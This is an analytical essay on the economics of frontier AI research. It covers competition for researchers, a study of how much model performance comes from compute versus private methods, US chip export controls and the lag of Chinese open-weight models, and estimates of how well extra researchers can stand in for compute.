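Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, its recruits could hope for a large gain when its shares began trading, which Google and Meta couldn't offer. OpenAI can still offer that prospect, but its trouble raising money has made the offer less attractive. ByteDance created something similar within a larger company by giving AI staff "Doubao shares", named after its chatbot. The shares have a stated price, and the company sometimes lets staff sell them back.

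### Buying a start-up for its staff

A company that wants to hire someone who runs a start-up can buy the start-up, mainly to get its staff. In 2024 Google instead paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google licensed the company's technology and hired both founders and part of the research team. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and he became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models when he returned.

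In a deal like this, the buyer makes individual job offers to the founders and key staff. It also pays the start-up for a licence, and the start-up uses much of that money to repay its investors. Because the start-up remains a separate company, the buyer avoids the usual merger review. 宁明亮Seerning counts at least six such deals in a little over two years, worth more than $40 billion. About half of that was Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with the chip designer Groq, so the total doesn't only reflect what companies paid to hire AI researchers. In January 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission said it would examine these arrangements, and three senators said they were effectively mergers.

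The employees left behind usually do much worse. When Microsoft hired nearly all of the staff of the start-up Inflection, it paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue. Early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their money, but ordinary employees' options were worth almost nothing, according to an analysis by the venture capital firm Founder Collective. The founders and a few senior people had the bargaining power because the buyer needed their agreement.

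A founder who refuses to sell a company can still lose its team to the would-be buyer. Meta reportedly offered about $1 billion for Thinking Machines, and when Mira Murati refused, it hired five of the founding team one at a time. If the reported size of his package is right, Meta was willing to pay more for one founder, Tulloch, than it had offered for the whole company.

### Why people leave anyway

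Shazeer stayed at Google for about two years after it spent $2.7 billion to bring him back, then left in June 2026 to join OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* quotes him calling it a difficult decision. Two days later, John Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic after nearly nine years at Google DeepMind. Jumper led the team behind AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and shared a Nobel Prize for it with DeepMind's chief executive. Both men already had plenty of money and recognition, so Google had little more of either to offer them.

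Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left that summer. She said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. A few days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that she was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and that some researchers want to earn what they can before automation weakens their position.

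Several of the prized recruits Meta hired at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI. Meta's long-serving chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, also left in November 2025 after the company asked him to report to the much younger Alexandr Wang. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," LeCun later told the Financial Times. He raised $1 billion for a new lab and staffed it almost entirely with people from Meta. A company can lose existing staff when it pays outsiders far more and puts them in charge.

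Broader data on departures are harder to interpret. Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 over the year to August 2026, according to People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles. The firm put Meta's yearly departure rate at about 19 percent, which implies a pool of roughly 4,100 people. Meta gave its famous pay packages to very few people, so most of those who left must have been ordinary research staff. *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (任雪芸, 2026) cites a recruiter who said that ByteDance's departures looked numerous partly because the company employs so many AI staff.

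Anthropic has gained most from these moves. OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, according to figures from the analytics firm SignalFire cited in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟钧渤, 2026). For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Some of this imbalance comes from Anthropic's growth. People in AI estimates that its research staff grew by 150 percent in a year, and a company hiring that fast will take people from every rival. Anthropic's appeal is still striking, given that one of its co-founders publicly refused to match Meta's offers. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the company's mission.

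### Non-compete periods and lawsuits

Google DeepMind sometimes uses non-compete clauses, which can stop a departing researcher from joining a competitor for six to 12 months, on full salary. For a researcher earning $1 million a year, that costs DeepMind up to $1 million. The company must think the delay is worth the money, which suggests that a researcher's knowledge loses much of its value within a year or that a year of their work matters a great deal to a rival. Such clauses are little use in California, where many American labs are based, because state law generally makes them void.

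Companies can also sue over secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Even if Apple wins, a court can more easily forbid the use of a particular document than stop someone from remembering which experiments failed.

ByteDance has relied more on pay. At the end of 2025 it increased its bonus budget by 35 percent and raised the salary limit at every grade, partly because top researchers' pay no longer fitted its old scale. Raises like these spread through the industry, and the labs together ended up paying far more for much the same people. For example, when another large Chinese company offered triple salaries to core engineers at leading start-ups, the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them.

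### The move from universities to companies

Universities can't afford to join this bidding. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of American AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. After 2017, researchers under 40 moved more often to large, long-established companies, while their moves to other firms stayed level. Akcigit and colleagues note that transformers work best with a lot of data and compute, which those companies had. The companies also had more money, so the pattern doesn't show whether the money or the data and compute attracted researchers more.

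Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry earned 63 percent more, published 64 percent fewer papers and obtained 530 percent more patents, relative to the second group. Comparing job changers with each other makes sense because people who move differ from those who stay, but the researchers who chose industry may have been losing interest in publishing anyway.

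*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that high pay harms science. Universities pay people to follow their curiosity and to criticise companies' products, and both become harder when the best young researchers leave. The paper cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as researchers with average citations ten years into theirs. The Atlantic counted more than 80 American professors hired by Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in the past few years.

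Sanders and Schneier also think that companies overrate individuals. They point out that papers by larger teams have more influence, and that even AlphaFold, which made Jumper famous, was a team's achievement. This is good evidence that teams matter, but it doesn't show that every member is equally easy to replace. Their advice to build strong institutions is also easier for a university to follow than for a lab that may lose customers if a rival releases its next model first. A lab can sensibly pay for a few months' lead even if science as a whole gains nothing from it.

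Some professors work part-time at companies, which lets them use industry's resources while still teaching. Professors disagree about whether these arrangements are becoming rarer, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). One at New York University said they were, because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

Sanders and Schneier want universities to pay junior researchers more, limit the pay of star professors and compete by offering intellectual freedom. Researchers do value that freedom, and they accept about 20 percent less pay for industry jobs that let them publish than for similar jobs that don't. But in 2021 an industry researcher had to earn $1.94 million to be in the top 1 percent. A 20 percent cut would leave $1.55 million, still about four times the university figure.

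## Whether know-how can make up for less compute

A researcher who cuts a lab's compute bill by 1 percent can be worth millions of dollars a year, but a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute needs far bigger savings to keep up, and they must be savings the rival can't copy. If skilled staff can find such savings, restricting a country's chips will hold its labs back very little; otherwise, talent matters mostly to labs that already have plenty of chips.

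One way to test whether know-how can make up for less compute is to compare models that companies trained with very different amounts of it. China is another test case because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. Chinese labs have still stayed within months of the leaders.

### A comparison of 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out how much of a model's performance came from compute, how much from methods shared across the field, and how much from a company's private methods, its "secret sauce". They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. They estimated compute as six times the number of parameters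 times the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

They then fitted an equation to the data:

log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that gets half the questions right has odds of 1. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to its log-odds, which multiplies its odds by 2.2 and raises its score to 69 percent. Another tenfold increase in compute raises it to 83 percent.

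The period effect measures how much models improved at a fixed level of compute as good methods spread. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models perform than small developers' models with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to each model and includes any errors in the data.

A tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an effect of 0.79. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 was 0.69, or about 0.88 of a tenfold step, which is equivalent to about 7.5 times as much compute (10^0.88). Because of shared methods, a given amount of compute therefore achieved as much in that period as about 7.5 times that amount would have in the year to September 2023.

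### Why compute dominates at the frontier but not below it

The best model in the study's first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 percent. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent and used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise these shares as 80 to 90 percent.

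They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15 percent. Google's Flan-UL2 was the first to reach that level, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with about a fiftieth of the compute. The table shows how much each source contributed to each change in log-odds.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
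|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods the field shares | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the growth in compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed, but GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for its compute, judging by OpenAI's other models. Among the small models, better methods made up for a fiftyfold cut in compute, and private methods contributed about as much as shared ones.

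Private methods look even more important when the study compares developers directly. Nvidia and Microsoft got as much out of one unit of compute as small developers got out of about 61. Models from the same company also differed widely. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th.

These results are compatible because compute varied even more than efficiency did. Being 61 times as efficient has the same effect as using 61 times as much compute, while compute at the frontier grew 5,000-fold. A frontier lab also competes with other good labs rather than with small developers. The study's estimates imply that OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as small developers and Anthropic about nine times, a negligible difference given the wide error margins. Neither Nvidia nor Microsoft, the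 two most efficient developers, had the top-scoring model in the first period or the last.

### How far to trust the estimates

The 88 percent figure is compute's share of GPT-4.5's advantage over a model that had very little compute, not its share of the gap between OpenAI and a rival in the same month. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in performance and developer effects explained 14 to 18 percent, while nearly half remained unexplained. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45 percent. That figure is a better guide to competition between labs than the 88 percent, and it leaves much more room for skill.

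OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size, so the study relies on an estimate from LifeArchitect.ai. If the model's true compute were a tenth of the study's figure, compute would still have grown 500-fold since Llama 2, which would account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points gained. The benefit of compute was also smaller among the major developers' larger models, where a tenfold increase added 0.47 to the log-odds. Using both the lower compute figure and this smaller benefit, compute would explain about half of the improvement at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates and still found that compute was the largest source of frontier progress.

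The study ranks DeepSeek as the least efficient of the ten major developers, although the lab is known for getting strong results with little compute. This is probably partly because of how the study counts compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is what their formula gives if all 671 billion count. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. That is about a fifteenth as much, so the study probably makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was.

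The study may instead overstate private skill at Nvidia and Microsoft, because some of what looks like skill may come from compute that somebody spent earlier on a bigger model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting parts out of a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The study counts the compute for that training but not for the larger model. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written.

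Mertens and colleagues also tested their results on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult math problems. Compute's share at the frontier was similar, at 73 to 75 percent. But models from the same company differed 186-fold in efficiency, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for math.

A more serious gap is that the study leaves out reasoning models, because it has no data on the compute they use when reasoning. Adding the ten available reasoning models lowered the share of frontier progress attributed to training compute, although compute remained the largest factor. Most reasoning models came out after March 2025, when the data end, so compute's share could be lower now. The study also leaves out the experiments behind each method, so it may miss how far a lab's private methods depend on having enough compute to find them.

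### American export controls, as they stand in December 2026

If compute matters as much as the study suggests, Chinese labs should be far behind. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, but the government restricted that too in 2023. The new rules also required a licence to sell controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, confirmed in May that this requirement still applies.

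In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory. This made it harder for Chinese companies to make their own AI chips.

The controls then became looser in one respect. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse a licence to sell China a chip as good as Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American customers. The seller must show that the sale won't take factory capacity away from chips for American users, which could be difficult while TSMC is short of wafers.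 The buyer must also screen the people who use the chips remotely.

Using chips remotely had become the largest legal way round the controls. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under American arms embargoes. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

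Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule applies above 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. An H100 counts for nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, a tiny number by frontier standards.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design doesn't need a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the end of the Biden administration that the government never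 enforced.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or stop serving them. The rule therefore can't explain anything about the models Chinese labs had released by December 2026.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

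The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in total, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power for about a million H100s, including cooling. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Some of that may involve the five newly restricted countries rather than Chinese customers, but it suggests that overseas rental had become a big business.

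### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Most leading Chinese labs release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which customers can use only through a service run by the developer or a partner. This gap is a reasonable guide to China's position because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

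In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between when a public closed model first reached a score and when an open-weight model that matched it became available. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, it matched a version of Claude that was 64 days old. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because a model's lag grows by a day every day until the lab releases a better one. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

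Other measures of general ability give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the lag on its own index averaged four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people, and finds a gap of about 4.4 months.

Chinese models do worse in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the previous version four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that earlier version significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed American models.

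How far open models appear to trail depends heavily on the choice of test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

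### What could explain such a small gap

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. The compute in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by roughly 20 months if methods stayed the same. But a follower can use newer methods than the leader had when it used the same amount of compute. Mertens and colleagues found that advances in shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective over a similar period. If both trends continued, a lab with a tenth of the compute would trail by roughly ten or eleven months.

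That is close to the gap on private benchmarks and much longer than the gap on public ones. Both rates are averages from earlier years, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that a follower with no special talent for saving compute could end up roughly where Chinese labs are on the tests that are hardest to train for. Only the shorter lags of three to seven months need a further explanation.

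DeepSeek has clearly invented some better methods. Its multi-head latent attention reduces the memory that a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Another method, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that beat the group's average, so the lab doesn't have to train a second model to judge them. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute encourages this kind of work, because a lab with smaller training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

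However, richer labs have more compute to test ideas, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer. Some methods also save proportionally more compute at larger sizes, which favours whoever can train the largest models. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect poorer labs to innovate much faster, and thinks the opposite is more likely.

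**Copying published ideas.** Once a lab shows that something works, others know it is worth trying. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January, 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. Epoch AI compares its estimate of R1's compute with a speculative guess for o1 of 4 × 10^25 operations, which is ten times as high.

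Even a lab that knows exactly what to copy needs time to train a model. If training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. A lag of three to five months is about what we would expect from a very good copier. Leaders can copy too, and open-weight releases make this easier. When both sides use the same method, the tenfold gap in compute remains.

A lab can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce the remaining ones. The lab skips much of the trial and error that the stronger model needed to find those answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

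DeepSeek distilled R1 by using it to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, while one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. On MATH, an easier set of problems, the smallest model scored 83.9 percent against R1's 97.3. Distillation passed on some abilities much better than others, so a model could score high on one test and still be far weaker than R1 on another.

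Distillation doesn't need an enormous amount of text. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI estimates, on patchy evidence, that distillation could make a poorer lab's compute go several times as far, though probably not ten times. The model still has to learn from its own attempts at hard problems, which takes compute and carefully built practice tasks. Distillation alone also can't take a lab past the leader, and a leader can limit it by keeping its best model private or choosing who may use it.

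**Chinese labs may have more chips than the export controls suggest.** DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023. Labs can keep using chips they bought before a rule took effect, and Chinese labs have also been able to rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they have in total, so their skill is hard to judge. By the same rough calculation as before, a lab with a third of the leader's compute would trail by only about five months. If Moonshot has that much, its results can be explained without unusual methods.

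China has plenty of AI researchers, and hundreds of people who can lead a large training run. But American labs can also hire excellent people and pay them more. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Good staff must be part of the reason that DeepSeek and Moonshot can copy so quickly. But they would explain a narrower gap with American labs only if they were better than those labs' staff, or if a shortage of chips led them to use their skills differently.

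Distillation and extra chips probably matter most, because they help followers much more than leaders.

### Skilled rivals or dependent followers

Those who favour talent can point out that the gap has stayed small while American companies have built data centres on an enormous scale. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, writes in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that he was surprised the leading closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given the differences in compute.

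Amazon's Ergo also fits the compute view poorly. Amazon planned more capital spending in 2026 than Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta, yet by Raschka's measure Ergo was 177 days behind the leaders on December 3, about three months further back than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon rents out much of its compute and may have used relatively little to train Ergo. But it could surely have found as many chips as Moonshot, so its problem was more likely know-how or priorities than a shortage of compute.

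Those who favour compute see the same gap as a sign of dependence. Chinese labs have followed closely for two years without taking the lead in general ability, as we would expect if they rely on the leaders to discover what works and use the leaders' models to train their own. Their larger lag on private tests fits this view, as does Lambert's observation that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores. Tang Jie of Z.ai, who has more reason than most to play down the gap, has said that it may be widening.

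Both sides can be right about different kinds of leverage. A skilled follower can stop the leader from getting far ahead, which matters a great deal to customers and to governments worried about a rival. But if the follower depends on the leader's discoveries, it has little influence on how fast the frontier advances. A slowdown at the compute-rich labs would then slow the followers too, once they had caught up.

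The November rule could help distinguish between these explanations. If rented chips have kept Chinese labs close, models that they begin training after February 2027 should fall further behind, but if skill has been the main reason, the gap should change little. The result will be hard to interpret because SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and serve customers from abroad, licensed H200s could replace some of the rented chips, and smuggling could increase.

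A change in access to the leading models would better test how much a lab relies on distillation. Suppose American labs kept a new model private for a year, or found a way to stop bulk copying of its answers. A lab that depends on distillation would take longer than usual to match that model, while one with strong methods of its own would take about as long as usual. Researchers would have to compare labs on abilities found only in that model, since labs could still distill the rest from other public models.

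The case for skill would be much stronger if leading labs regularly adopted methods that first appeared in Chinese papers, and if Chinese models did equally well on new private tests. The most useful missing number is the total compute of each Chinese lab, including experiments, rented chips and any that reached it illegally. With that number, researchers could compare a lab such as Moonshot with an American lab that has the same amount of compute, instead of with Anthropic.

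## Whether more researchers can stand in for more experiments

Comparing Moonshot with Anthropic can't show how well researchers can replace chips, because the labs differ in so many other ways. Suppose instead that a single lab hires more researchers while its compute stays fixed. They might choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and stop hopeless runs early, so that the lab learns more from each chip. If so, a lab that can't get more chips can still speed up by hiring. But the new researchers might end up waiting for the same chips as everyone else, and in that case whoever supplies the chips determines how fast the lab progresses.

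### A formula for research output

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much a firm produces from given inputs. The usual one in this debate has two inputs, research compute (K) and researchers (L):

research output = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to people, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because σ stays the same however many chips or people the lab has.

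The formula takes a kind of average of the two inputs. When σ is close to 0, the smaller input almost entirely determines the result, so the inputs are strong complements. When σ is well above 1, a large amount of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), and a 1 percent increase in researchers raises output by the same percentage whatever the amounts of the two inputs.

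Suppose researchers and compute have equal weight and both start at 1, so output is also 1. If σ is 0.1, r is −9. When the lab doubles its researchers but not its compute, the average of 2^−9 (about 0.002) and 1 is 0.501. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives an output of 1.08, a gain of 8 percent. The table shows output for other elasticities and larger increases in staff, with the same compute.

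| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Doubling the staff has a similar effect whether the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is 0.7, which makes them complements, or 2.58, which makes them substitutes. The effects differ clearly only when a lab hires on an enormous scale. Ordinary hiring therefore gives a lab little evidence about what a very large increase in staff would do.

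### Two opposite answers from the same four labs

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Eleven are from DeepMind.

They used the way labs respond to prices. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use σ percent more compute per researcher. This gives an equation in logarithms:

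ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The elasticity of substitution is the slope of the line through the data. Each company has its own constant, so a lab that has always used more compute per person than others doesn't distort the result. The estimate was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. The margin of error is wide, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data.

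Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. As frontier models grow, a lab may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So they counted the number of frontier-size experiments a lab could afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. This adds a term to the equation:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

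The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments fell to −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

### How the same facts produce both results

Suppose, for example, that a lab has 100 researchers, who cost $1 million each, and spends $100 million on research compute. Ten years later, a unit of compute costs a tenth as much, but training a frontier model takes 50 times as much compute. If the lab keeps the same number of researchers at the same pay and runs the same number of frontier-size experiments, its compute spending rises to $500 million while its researchers still cost $100 million.

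The elasticity depends on whether an economist counts raw compute or experiments. The price of raw compute falls tenfold and compute per researcher rises fiftyfold, which is a very strong response to price, with an elasticity of about 1.7. But the price of each experiment rises fivefold while the number per researcher stays the same, so counting experiments gives an elasticity of zero.

Similarly, compute at the real labs became far cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-size experiment became more expensive. The choice between the two estimates therefore depends on whether researchers need to run experiments on models close in size to the final one.

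Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the count of experiments over raw compute. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the slope, but adding it removed the effect completely. But they had no separate data on research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent $1 on research compute for every $3 on training compute in 2024, so they assumed that every lab's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year.

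This assumption weakens the lower estimate most. It keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant in the data, although the calculation is supposed to show how labs adjust that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

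The ratio is doubtful even for 2024. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research compute over several years, and guesses that the company actually spent $2 billion on research compute that year and $3 billion on training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two. Figures from Denain and Wu imply that labs spend roughly $3 to $9 on other R&D compute for every $1 on final runs. Wu also worked on the elasticity study. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the ratios would be lower if measured in operations instead of dollars. An error in the ratio would do no harm if each lab's ratio had stayed constant for the whole decade, but that seems unlikely.

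The other data are patchy too. The staff counts include people who do no research. The wage data come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute depends on guesses about which chips each lab was using.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to these choices. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes. It is so close to 1, though, that the difference would hardly matter in practice. With equal weights, unlimited researchers could still speed up research nearly 300-fold.

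### Estimates before and since

An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), found an elasticity of about 1. It used papers on two tasks, recognising what is in an image and finding objects within it. The study estimated the compute behind each model, scored the researchers' skill from their publication records, and compared both with the model's performance. Its approximation works best when the elasticity is near 1, so it could miss a value far from 1. Image models were also small enough that many university teams could afford to train them.

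Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied the whole field over several decades. AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. Their model fits this pattern well with a weight of 0.20 on compute and 0.80 on researchers, but it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so the fit can't confirm that value.

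Douglas and Verstyuk's weights probably don't suit a frontier lab, because they come from American research organisations in general. At an elasticity of 1, an input's weight should equal its share of spending. Anthropic's 2025 budget, excluding the cost of serving users, gives compute a weight of about 0.59. Doubling the researchers would then raise output by 33 percent, compared with 74 percent under Douglas and Verstyuk's weights.

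Two economics papers from the autumn of 2026 discuss the problem but don't provide a better estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive". In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83, but that figure comes from an existing economic model and describes how well one research task replaces another. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute that experiments need.

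Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs measure the elasticity directly, by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute. This would be expensive, though less so if AI systems replaced some of the staff. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A survey like this could detect an elasticity near zero, because managers would say that doubling the staff alone achieves almost nothing. It could not easily distinguish 0.7 from 2.58, because those values predict gains of 38 and 47 percent, and few managers can guess that precisely. An experiment with randomised teams would have the same problem unless the lab varied the teams' resources by much more than a factor of two.

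### The argument over a hard limit

At any elasticity below 1, fixed compute limits the speed of research, however many researchers are added. Researchers at Epoch AI had warned of this, citing an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that figure would limit AI research to five or six times its present speed. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, argues against using such figures. It considers AI systems as the extra researchers, but most of its arguments also apply to people.

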